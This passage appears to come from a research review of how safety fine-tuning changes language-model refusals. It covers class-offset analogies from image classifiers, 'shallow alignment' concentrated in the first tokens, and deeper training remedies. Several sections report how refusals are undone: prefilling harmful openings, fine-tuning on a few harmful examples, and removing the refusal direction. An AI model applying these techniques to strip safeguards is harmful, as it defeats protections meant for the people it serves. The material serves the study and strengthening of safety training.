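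Features learned from unbalanced data are not always good. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?*, trained a small network on a long-tailed set of handwritten digits. It recognised 99.1% of the common digits and none of the rare ones. Balancing the data throughout training raised the figure for rare digits to 77.7%, and retraining only the final layer did much worse. The set-up was unusually harsh, because the network had to represent each image with just two numbers. But on ImageNet-LT and another set of photographs, retraining the final layer was the best of the three approaches. However, Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*, also warn that features tend to become biased towards common classes.

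A network may also have too few examples of a rare class to learn from. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that a network trained on ImageNet-LT recognised rare classes only about half as often in test images as in its training images, while it recognised common classes well in both. A logit offset can make the network predict a rare class more often, but it cannot make up for the missing training examples.

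### The prior a model has learned

*Prior2Posterior* calculates the prior by averaging a trained model's predictions over the training images, instead of using the class frequencies. In a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, this effective prior was higher than the class frequencies for the most common classes and lower for the others. A correction based on class frequencies would therefore leave some of the bias in place.

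*Prior2Posterior* offers the explanation that networks overfit common classes, underfit rare ones and do not learn the true posterior. A calculation shows that if the final layer has a free constant for each class, each class's average predicted probability equals its frequency in the training data at any exact minimum of the ordinary training loss. So if the two differ on the training images, either training stopped short of a minimum or the loss or data was changed during training.

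Correcting the logits with the effective prior instead of class frequencies made only a small difference for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, with a hundredfold imbalance between the most and least common classes, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 52.9% with class frequencies and to 53.4% with the effective prior. The gain was larger for a classifier trained with an adjusted loss. On CIFAR-10 with a 200-fold imbalance, this classifier still had some of the bias that its training should have removed, and correcting for it raised accuracy from 80.8% to 85.8%.

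Other results suggest that class frequencies are only a rough guide. Menon and colleagues reduced the error on CIFAR-10 to 22.6% with the standard adjustment, and to 19.1% with the best strength for that data set. When Zhu and colleagues applied the adjustment during training, the theoretically correct strength of 1 was not the best on most data sets. They point out that the proof behind it assumes unlimited data. *Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) uses a correction learned from the network's internal features instead of class counts.

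The share of refusals in a safety data set is likely to be just as rough a guide to the offset it produces.

### Fine-tuning on half the classes

Long-tailed training is an imperfect comparison for safety fine-tuning because its rare classes were rare from the start. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers that had learned a set of classes and then seemed to lose some of them.

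The main experiment used a network trained on photographs of 1,000 classes and then fine-tuned on pictures in other styles. One data set, ImageNet-R, contained paintings, cartoons and similar images, and the other, ImageNet-S, contained sketches. The fine-tuning data covered a random half of the classes in each set. The other half, the absent classes, were in the original photographs but not in the fine-tuning data. The test used pictures in the new style from both halves.

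Averaged over the two data sets, accuracy on the fine-tuned classes rose from 23.5% to 81.3%, while accuracy on the absent classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%. By that measure, the network had almost completely forgotten the absent classes.

To find out what had gone wrong, Mai and colleagues split the softmax probability of an absent class c into two factors:

P(c | x) = P(absent group | x) × P(c | x, absent group)

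The first factor is the total probability that the network assigns to the absent classes for picture x. The second is how it divides that probability among them. These factors correspond to the probability of complying and the within-compliance distribution.

Restricting the network's predictions to the absent classes tests the second factor on its own. The table compares this within-group accuracy with ordinary accuracy on absent classes, where the network can predict any class. Office-Home contains images of everyday objects in four visual styles. VTAB is a collection of varied image tasks, and the study used eight of them. The within-group figures are averages of the published results for each data set or pair of styles.

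| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy before fine-tuning | Ordinary accuracy after | Within-group accuracy before | Within-group accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S | 23.8% | 3.5% | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 22.4% | 71.5% | 73.7% |
| VTAB | 57.4% | 39.1% | 64.6% | 68.9% |

On all three benchmarks, the network became better at telling the absent classes apart, even though it almost stopped predicting some of them. It rarely predicted those classes because the first factor had moved too far towards the fine-tuned classes.

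A test of the features supported this. Mai and colleagues set aside the final layer and assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean, computed from held-out images of every class. Accuracy on absent classes in the two ImageNet sets rose from 32.5% with the original features to 50.5% with the fine-tuned ones, even though the method chose among all classes. Fine-tuning on sketches of some objects had apparently taught the network about sketches in general.

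### Correcting the shift with one number

If only the first factor is wrong, a single number should correct most of the error. Mai and colleagues added the same constant γ to the logit of every absent class:

predicted class = the class with the highest value of z_c + γ × [1 if c is absent, otherwise 0]

This multiplies the odds of the absent group by exp(γ) for every picture. It does not affect the ranking within either group.

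It is hard to choose γ without labelled pictures of the absent classes. One method, the average logit gap, computes the average logit of the incorrect fine-tuned classes minus the average logit of the absent classes for each fine-tuning picture, then sets γ to the average of this difference over all the pictures. The method assumes that incorrect classes should score about the same in both groups, as they did before fine-tuning.

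The other method, pseudo cross-validation, imitates the problem using the available data. It splits the fine-tuned classes into two sets, trains a copy of the original network on one set, and finds the γ that balances accuracy between the two sets. It repeats this with three different splits. Mai and colleagues also chose a γ using the test data to see how well a correction could work, though this would not be possible in practice.

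| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S | Fine-tuned classes | Absent classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3% | 3.5% | 43.3% |
| With γ from the average logit gap | 80.3% | 30.5% | 55.9% |
| With γ from pseudo cross-validation | 60.1% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| With γ chosen on the test data | 73.6% | 47.6% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuned on all classes instead | 72.4% | 69.8% | 71.1% |

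Setting γ by the average logit gap raised accuracy on the absent classes by 27 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the fine-tuned classes by only one. Setting it by pseudo cross-validation raised accuracy on the absent classes by about 50 points but lowered accuracy on the fine-tuned classes by 21. Pseudo cross-validation did better on the absent classes than the γ chosen on the test data, because that γ was the best for overall accuracy. A larger γ moves predictions from the fine-tuned classes to the absent ones, so the amount recovered depends on how many errors on the fine-tuned classes the user will accept.

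An estimated γ can also be too large. On VTAB, pseudo cross-validation raised accuracy on absent classes from 39.1% to 67.8%, but accuracy on the fine-tuned classes fell from 86.4% to 47.1%. Overall accuracy was lower than with no correction.

The corrected ImageNet figures of 47.6% and 54.0% exceed the within-group accuracy of 46.6%, which should be the upper limit for absent classes because adding γ cannot change which absent class ranks highest. The two tests may have used different lists of candidate classes, since the original network also had 800 classes that do not appear in ImageNet-R. The averages for Office-Home and VTAB do not have this conflict. On Office-Home, the γ chosen on the test data raised accuracy on absent classes from 22.4% to 66.9%, slightly above the 65.5% before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the fine-tuned classes was still 79.1%, compared with 61.8% before fine-tuning.

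The network trained on all classes, in the last row of the table, scored 69.8%, 22 points above the 47.6% reached with the correction. This gap does not measure forgetting, because the network in the last row had trained on pictures of the absent classes in the new style. Damage is better measured against the original network, and by that standard the ImageNet and Office-Home networks had recovered fully. The study did not test whether they could still recognise ordinary photographs as well as before.

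### Why the absent classes kept their order

During fine-tuning, a class gains from pictures that carry its label and loses from all the others. An absent class has no pictures of its own, so it only loses. For a picture with features h, ordinary training changes the weight vector of absent class c by

−(step size) × P(c | x) × h

All the absent classes therefore move away from the same sets of features. Mai and colleagues found that the weight vectors of the absent classes moved in very similar directions, while those of the fine-tuned classes moved apart. After fine-tuning on the ImageNet sets, the pattern of similarities among the absent classes barely changed, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 1 means no change.

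Suppose every absent class's weight vector changed by the same vector d. For a picture with features h, all their logits would then change by d · h, and their order would stay the same. But d · h varies by picture, so the shift between the groups does too. A single γ can match the average shift and still be too small for some pictures and too large for others. For refusal, the equivalent would be an offset between refusing and complying that varies by request, while the distribution over compliant responses stays intact.

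### Where a fixed correction fails

The result depends partly on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes, and on its settings. Mai and colleagues compared six optimisers. With plain gradient descent, the result held across a wide range of settings. Adam and other adaptive optimisers did clearly worse with badly chosen settings, but matched plain gradient descent when the learning rate and weight decay were small enough. This matters for the comparison with refusal because developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it.

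Freezing the final layer during fine-tuning made the features worse. In the nearest-class-mean test on Office-Home, accuracy on absent classes was 73.7% before fine-tuning, 75.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 69.5% after fine-tuning with the final layer frozen. Mai and colleagues suggest that training always pushes the scores of absent classes down, and that when the final layer is frozen, it can only do this by changing the features.

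There were exceptions even with ordinary fine-tuning. Within-group accuracy fell by about 3 points on a flower data set and on a texture data set, so the network did lose some of its ability to tell the absent classes apart in those cases. The length of training can matter too. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) tracked CLIP, a model that matches images to text, during fine-tuning. For a long stretch of training, its confidence on unseen classes changed much more than its accuracy, but in later passes through the data its accuracy declined as well. Correcting the confidence alone would not reverse that decline.

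Wang and colleagues prove that fixed offsets must fail under certain conditions. They describe a classifier trained on many cats and few leopards. It gives leopard a probability of 44% for a clear picture of a leopard, 30% for a distant one and 33% for a picture of a cat. The log-odds of leopard are then −0.24, −0.85 and −0.71. Classifying the distant leopard correctly requires an offset above 0.85, but any offset above 0.71 causes the cat to be classified as a leopard.

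More generally, suppose class u is correct for one input and class v for another. If the model's score for u minus its score for v is no higher on the first input than on the second, no fixed offsets can rank the correct class higher on both. Fixed offsets change that difference by the same amount on every input.

How well a fixed offset to the logits works depends on the task, even among language tasks. Wang and colleagues tested fixed offsets learned from labelled data, with and without an additional correction that varied with the input. On three image datasets, the fixed offsets were nearly sufficient, and the additional correction raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. But it raised accuracy on rare classes by 5.5 points when a fine-tuned language model sorted requests to a virtual assistant into 60 types. It added about 2 points on news headlines and on named entities, and almost nothing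 on emotions.

Logit adjustment also fails if the class-conditional distribution p(x|y) changes. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, fine-tuned CLIP on long-tailed data using a logit-adjusted loss. When all classes are equally common in the test data, the posterior in the training data satisfies

p_train(y|x) ∝ p_test(y|x) × p_train(y) × [p_train(x|y) / p_test(x|y)]

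Logit adjustment corrects for p_train(y) and assumes that the ratio in brackets is 1. After full fine-tuning of CLIP, the features of rare-class training images no longer had the same spread as those of new images from the same classes, which suggests that the ratio was not 1. The ratio also varies with x, so a fixed number per class cannot correct it.

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on common classes but lowered it on rare ones. Its overall accuracy was slightly lower than that of training only the final layer, with 72.9% against 73.5% on ImageNet-LT and 46.4% against 48.5% on Places-LT, a dataset of scenes. Updating only 0.1% to 2% of the weights avoided most of the distortion and gave better results. The amount of change therefore matters as well as the data, and a logit offset is more likely to correct a model after light fine-tuning than after heavy fine-tuning.

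### What carries over to refusal

In the analogy to safety fine-tuning, the fine-tuned classes correspond to refusals, the absent classes to compliant answers, and within-group accuracy to the quality of a model's answers when it complies. A classifier that was right about absent classes only 3.5% of the time could still tell them apart from one another, so a language model that refuses 99% of harmful requests may still be able to answer them well. The analogy illustrates this possibility but isn't evidence about language models, because the two cases differ in several ways.

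One difference from safety training is that the image networks never saw a picture of an absent class during fine-tuning. Safety training uses the harmful requests themselves and teaches the model to refuse them. The equivalent for a classifier would be to train it on pictures of the absent classes with the wrong labels, which Mai and colleagues did not try.

Training on the harmful requests themselves can change the within-compliance distribution. If a model could set the logit of each answer separately, one step of training on a refusal would lower the logit of every other answer in proportion to its probability. In an earlier invented example, the model answered a harmful request in detail 57% of the time and vaguely 38% of the time. A step of size 1 lowers the two logits by 0.57 and 0.38, so the share of detailed answers among compliant ones falls from 60% to 55%. The logit of the most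 likely compliant answer falls the most, and in a well-informed model that answer may be the correct one. Real models share weights between answers, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

DPO and reinforcement learning can be even more selective. They may lower the probability of one particular harmful answer, such as a correct procedure, without lowering that of a vague answer to the same request. The image experiments don't test this. They also involve only one choice per image, so they don't show how small errors can accumulate over the many choices in a technical answer.

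The image experiments suggest a test in which researchers sample many answers to each harmful request from a model before and after safety training, discard the refusals, and have experts grade the rest for accuracy. This would measure the equivalent of within-group accuracy without estimating an offset. At a refusal rate of 99%, getting one compliant answer would take about 100 samples on average.

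If the model's compliant answers to each request were as good and as varied after safety training as before, the training would have changed only the odds of refusing. Worse answers would indicate rewriting or removal, and stronger elicitation would be needed to tell which.

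## Whether the change is confined to the first words of the answer

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, so any change in the odds of refusing has to take effect at particular tokens, and the position of those tokens is evidence about what training changed. According to one influential account, safety training mainly alters the first few words of an answer and leaves the rest much as it was in the base model.

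### How a few tokens can carry a change of prior

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of an answer with T tokens is a product of T terms:

P(y | request) = P(y₁ | request) × P(y₂ | request, y₁) × … × P(y_T | request, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

If the first token determines whether the answer is a refusal, training can apply a constant offset at that token alone. An offset of 5, which raised a refusal probability from 5% to 89% in an earlier example, makes every compliant answer about eight times less likely, because the probability of its first token falls by that factor and the conditional probabilities of its later tokens stay the same. The relative probabilities of compliant answers do not change, so training can shift the prior over answers that may be hundreds of tokens long by changing only the first token's probabilities.

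Real refusals often become clear only after a few tokens, since "I" can begin "I cannot help" or "I can show you". A constant offset raises the probability of every refusing answer relative to every compliant one by the same factor, even when the answers share a beginning. It therefore multiplies the odds of refusing by that factor after any partial answer. If a partial answer has a 1% chance of ending in a refusal, an offset of 5 raises that chance to 60%. Once a refusal is either certain or impossible, the offset no longer changes the next-token probabilities.

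A constant offset therefore predicts that the trained and original models differ mostly near the start of an answer. But finding that pattern wouldn't show that the offset is constant. A change confined to the first token could still be much larger for harmful requests than for harmless ones, because the model has processed the whole request by then. It could also raise the probability of one compliant opening relative to another, which would change the mix of compliant answers.

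### The evidence for shallow alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and they counted only a score of 5 as harmful.

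The chat models' refusals nearly always opened with the same few words. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then gave the base models openings like these and let them write the rest.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
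| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the last opening, the base models were nearly as safe as the chat versions, which gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time with no opening supplied. Pretraining had evidently taught the base models how a refusal continues, so safety training would only have to teach them to begin one. The experiment shows only that safety training could work this way.

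Qi and colleagues took harmful answers written by another model and measured, at each token, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chat model's next-token probabilities and the base model's. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, when the chat model's predictions were fairly close to the base model's, though the divergence was not zero. This is some of the most direct evidence that the distribution of answers the model gives when it complies largely survives safety fine-tuning.

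If refusals depend on their opening words, a different opening should weaken them. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Even then, more than two fifths of the answers did not get the top harm score, so the opening words may not account for all of the protection.

The same researchers also fine-tuned the chat model on a small set of harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, and those tokens' probabilities moved furthest from the original model's. The rise from 1.5% to 87.9% is about 6.2 in log-odds, similar in size to the offsets that refusal training would need to add.

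To test whether the early tokens mattered causally, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens much less. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful examples, the penalty reduced the rate of harmful answers from 88.9% to 4.6% in Llama and from 81.6% to 1.9% in Gemma. Protecting the opening was enough to keep the models refusing when they wrote their answers from the beginning, but this is little evidence of how they would have continued a harmful answer that had already been started.

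Researchers had already seen a similar pattern outside safety. In 2023, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 requests. For each token in the chat model's answers, the researchers checked how the base model ranked that token given the text before it. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the exceptions were words of style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry", and the differences shrank as the answer went on.

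These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. At every position, the base model was given all the chat model's earlier words, so it never had to produce an answer on its own. In a 300-token answer, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, any of which could change the rest of the answer. The result is good evidence that the base model had the knowledge these answers used. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, but most of the requests did not test refusal.

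### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training rarely shows a model what to do once a harmful answer has begun. People who write example refusals do not start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful beginning, so the reward cannot correct what would follow it.

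*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. Supervised training raises the logit of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. A base model may give the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, but later words become easier to predict once the refusal has begun, so the first word gets most of the correction.

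Their theorem assumes that after some point the base model gives each next token in the training answer a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the next-token probabilities is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the logits. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.14C. But in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the measured probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, which the researchers call only a soft version of their assumption. At ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which rules out nothing. The theorem explains why corrections should be weaker on later tokens, but it doesn't explain why they would be almost zero.

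*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points to another asymmetry. Every later prediction depends on the early tokens, so the weights that govern the early tokens receive gradients from many terms of the loss. On either explanation, the change is shallow because of the usual data and objectives, and different training could extend it further into the answer.

### Training that reaches further into the answer

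Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, mixing in ordinary instructions to preserve helpfulness. In half of the training cases, the example answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. After this training, when given the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful answers only 2.8% to 4.5% of the time. It also diverged more from the base model at later token positions than it had before, and it remained nearly as helpful on a standard comparison.

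More recent work measures the effect token by token. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, started from three models whose safeguards had been removed. They compared ordinary DPO with a version that moves from easy to hard examples in stages and updates the reference model between stages. For each token y_t of an unsafe answer, they define suppression as

δ(t) = log P_before(y_t | request, earlier tokens) − log P_after(y_t | request, earlier tokens)

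Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 after ordinary DPO and 9.0 after the staged version. Suppression of 3.3 means a token is about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 means about 8,000 times less likely.

Even the lower figure is far too large to come only from a change in the odds of refusing. Such a change divides the probability of every compliant answer to a request by the same factor, so the suppression summed over the whole answer equals the natural logarithm of that factor. If the chance of complying fell from 90% to 0.1%, the sum would be 6.8. Suppression under ordinary DPO averaged 3.3 per position over 81 positions, which adds up to about 267 for an answer that covers all of them.

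Ordinary DPO must therefore have made these particular answers much less likely than other compliant ones, unless the chance of complying had become extremely small. That seems unlikely, because the DPO-trained models still gave harmful answers 34% to 60% of the time when the researchers supplied a harmful opening. Some of the lost probability had apparently gone to other harmful wordings. This counts as rewriting, though the new wordings could carry much the same information. Lambert's observation that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a training pair may explain part of the drop.

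In tests reported in *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025), deeper training greatly increased refusals, but they still became less frequent as the harmful text grew longer. One test used 500 tokens of harmful text, five times the length in Qi and colleagues' training examples. Gemma-2-9B almost never refused at that length, while a version given the deeper training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set.

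Zhang and colleagues also found that models can represent harm long after they have stopped refusing. They paused an answer partway through, inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and applied a linear probe to the model's internal state at that marker. The probe separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy and still detected harmful text up to 2,500 tokens into the answer. It worked even in a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse. Probes on the last word of the answer were less accurate.

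This fits the view that detecting harm and refusing are separate steps, with detection operating throughout the answer and refusal triggered mainly at the start. However, the inserted marker may produce part of the signal, because it makes the network process the conversation as if a new answer were about to begin. The signal may therefore be weaker when the model writes without interruption.

### Models that reason before answering

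Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their answer, so the first words the user sees may come long after the decision to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open models on 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, sampling several chains of thought for each request and several answers for each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains for the same request, so the reasoning affected whether the model refused.

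The researchers then looked for the point in the reasoning that decided the outcome, using 32 requests per model for which different chains led to opposite outcomes. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning was often decisive. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome was decided gradually. Only the Llama model fits the shallow picture, with the start of the reasoning in place of the start of the answer. The researchers selected requests that could lead to either outcome, so this difference between the models may not hold for clearly harmful ones.

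Another weak point is at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusals from a model's internal state. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The probe may have tracked harm more than any tendency to refuse, because its training examples paired refusals with harmful requests and ordinary answers with harmless ones. But disabling a small set of attention heads that lowered the predicted chance of refusal also made the models refuse more, so the drop contributes to their failure to refuse.

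Training on safety reasoning can change responses beyond their first words, as usually measured by divergence from the base model. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method kept this divergence high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. Some of the divergence could reflect a new style of reasoning, because the training taught models a fixed pattern of assessing a request, explaining the danger, refusing and offering an alternative.

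In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B assess each request, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. Reinforcement learning changed the token probabilities throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the effect faded afterwards. When the researchers replaced the decision with "refuse", even the models without reinforcement learning gave safe replies every time, much like the base models that received a refusal opening.

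When the researchers replaced the decision with "comply", the untrained models' safety collapsed, but the trained models remained much safer, so training had changed more than the choice of label. This does not rule out a constant offset, because a model can still either refuse or comply after the word "comply", and a constant offset would raise the odds that it refuses. To detect rewriting, the researchers would have had to compare the replies that did comply.

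The view that safety training changes only the first words of the answer is only partly true of reasoning models. A short stretch of text can still determine whether the model refuses, but where that stretch occurs depends on the training, and in some models no single stretch determines it.

### Suppression and removal

Depth describes the positions in an answer where training has made harmful text less likely. A model that suppresses such text at every position could still be able to write it, as could a model that refuses with its first word.

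Harmful behaviour survived the deeper training methods. Kumar and colleagues' staged training made typical unsafe tokens thousands of times less likely, but models still gave harmful answers 15% to 29% of the time when the test supplied a harmful opening. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to recover from harmful beginnings remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples, though often less so than the original model. Neither test graded technical accuracy, so they don't show how competent the harmful answers were.

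Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found traces of the starting model even after training on safety reasoning. When their trained models gave unsafe answers, the token probabilities were closer to the starting model's than when they gave safe ones. They also sampled eight answers and kept the one whose internal state least resembled the starting model's, which reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three test sets. They infer that the unsafe answers come from behaviour the starting model already had. The drop in successful attacks supports this inference. The difference in token probabilities alone would be weak evidence, since safe answers in a newly learned style would also differ more from the starting model.

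*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) concludes that safety training makes existing refusal patterns more likely and suppresses harmful abilities without eliminating them. It relies on studies in which reinforcement learning changed how often models used reasoning skills they already had. The analogy is plausible, but safety training sometimes penalises particular harmful answers, and those studies do not show how such penalties affect the underlying abilities.

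A change confined to the first words of an answer is stronger evidence that an ability survived than a change throughout the answer is that the ability was lost. If a fine-tuned model is given the start of a correct technical answer and assigns nearly the same probabilities to the next tokens as the base model does, it has probably kept most of what it needs to write such an answer. But the published curves average the difference between the two models over many answers and tokens, and most of those tokens are ordinary words. The average difference could stay low even if training had changed the probabilities of the few tokens that name the right chemical or quantity.

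## How easily refusal is undone, and how much ability returns

A small amount of further training can make a safety-trained model comply with almost any request. Many people infer that safety training never removed the underlying ability, which is plausible because a few dozen examples could hardly have taught a model chemistry or programming. But an experiment that only counts refusals can't establish this. It shows how fragile the refusals were, but not how good the new answers are or whether their content came from what the model already knew or from the new training.

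### What a recovery test needs

A sound test grades answers for accuracy and compares the safety-trained model with a reference model and a control. The reference model either never had safety training or has learned to comply with every request. The control resembles the safety-trained model but never had the ability. The safety-trained model and the control then receive the same further training. In the invented example below, the reference model scores 80% on a difficult task, and the safety-trained model starts at 5% because it refuses.

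| Safety-trained model afterwards | Control afterwards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 20% | The ability survived safety training |
| 78% | 76% | The further training taught the task |
| 45% | 20% | Some ability survived, and the rest was lost or the elicitation was too weak |
| 20% | 20% | The ability is gone, or this method cannot reach it |

Jain and colleagues could build a control for their story-writing experiment because the models were small. Building one for a large model would mean repeating all of pretraining without the relevant text.

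An easier alternative is to train the model further on data that does not contain the missing content. If the model is trained to comply with requests about one subject and then answers accurately about another, it cannot have copied those answers from the new data.

Automatic judges of harm can mistake incoherent text for harmful text. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. A Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions answered many of the unsafe questions with a single character. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, labelled many of these replies as unsafe. The Qwen model's measured rate of harm rose as its text became less coherent, so a loss of capability looked like a loss of safety. The researchers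 also found that a judge of harmfulness and a judge of refusal could lead to different conclusions about the same fine-tuning.

### From the first reversals to the safety gap

Researchers established in 2023 and 2024 that refusals are easy to undo. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites four studies from 2023 in which fine-tuning on very little data cancelled safety training. One of them, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, found that even harmless data could weaken refusals. In 2024, as described earlier, Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, and Qi, Panda and colleagues undid refusals in six steps. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that it is often unclear whether such fine-tuning elicits hidden abilities or reintroduces them.

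Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the increase in their product of accuracy and compliance, described earlier, when someone removes a model's safeguards. In the Llama-3 family, accuracy on the multiple-choice biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. If both complied with 95% of dangerous requests without safeguards, their products would be 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards, the product is close to zero for nearly all the models, so the gap grows with size mainly because larger models are more accurate.

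The product is only a rough guide to danger. Each question in the knowledge test has four options, so a model that guessed at random and complied with 95% of requests would score about 0.24, nearly half the smallest model's 0.52. Accuracy and compliance are also measured on different sets of questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product would overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in the knowledge test.

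They also had another model rate answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, and found a loss in quality that was not visible in the multiple-choice scores. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while removing the refusal direction hardly changed them. Both methods started from the same safety-trained models, so the loss must come from the fine-tuning that removed the safeguards. The test included no models from before safety training, so it cannot show whether that training had also lowered quality.

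### Why refusals give way so easily

Refusal may be easy to undo more because of how models learn it than because of the abilities beneath it. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), half of Llama-3-8B's responses to 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of responses. The researchers then trained models to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject. The models learned both equally fast and reproduced them almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for requests outside the training data. Models therefore seem to learn a stock refusal much as they learn an arbitrary string, with little connection to what the request means.

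Zhang and colleagues report that safety lasts longer when the training responses explain what is harmful about the particular request. In Mistral-7B, however, further fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses from 24% to 87% in the version trained on hard refusals, and from 11% to 70% in the version trained on explanatory responses. Both increases are about 3.0 in log-odds, so by this measure the second version ended up safer because it had started safer. The increases were also similar in Qwen2.5-7B, at 1.1 and 1.3. In a third pairing of model and data, the explanatory responses did lead to a smaller increase, 1.0 compared with 1.7 for hard refusals.

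Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of why a narrow set of refusals would be fragile. Let a be the probability that the model's response is aligned, which here means a refusal. Let p_i be the probability of each next token given that the response will be aligned, and q_j the same for responses that will not be. In the simplest case, supervised training on new data changes a in proportion to

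a(1 − a) × [ −a Σ p_i² + (1 − a) Σ q_j² + pull of the new data ]

The researchers call the first two terms in the brackets, taken together, the rebound force. It arises because supervised training lowers each token's logit in proportion to the probability the model currently gives that token. Suppose a is 0.9 and non-aligned responses have ten equally likely openings, so that Σ q_j² is 0.1. If every refusal opens with the same token, Σ p_i² is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If refusals also have ten equally likely openings, it is only −0.08. The rebound would therefore be about eleven times as strong when every refusal opens the same way. The derivation assumes that the way training on one prompt affects another stays fairly stable during fine-tuning.

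The same theory predicts that a model that has lost its alignment will regain it faster than it first learned it, and Huang and colleagues observed this in experiments on safety and on sentiment. Refusal training thus leaves traces even after the refusals are gone, so a model stripped of its safeguards is an imperfect stand-in for the model that existed before safety training.

### Harmful and harmless data can teach the same move

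*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning on harmful examples, as in a deliberate attack, can teach a model the same thing as fine-tuning on harmless ones, where the damage is accidental. In both cases the model starts out inclined to refuse a training request, and the example answer trains it to comply. This shift from refusal to compliance may carry over to harmful requests that never appeared in the data.

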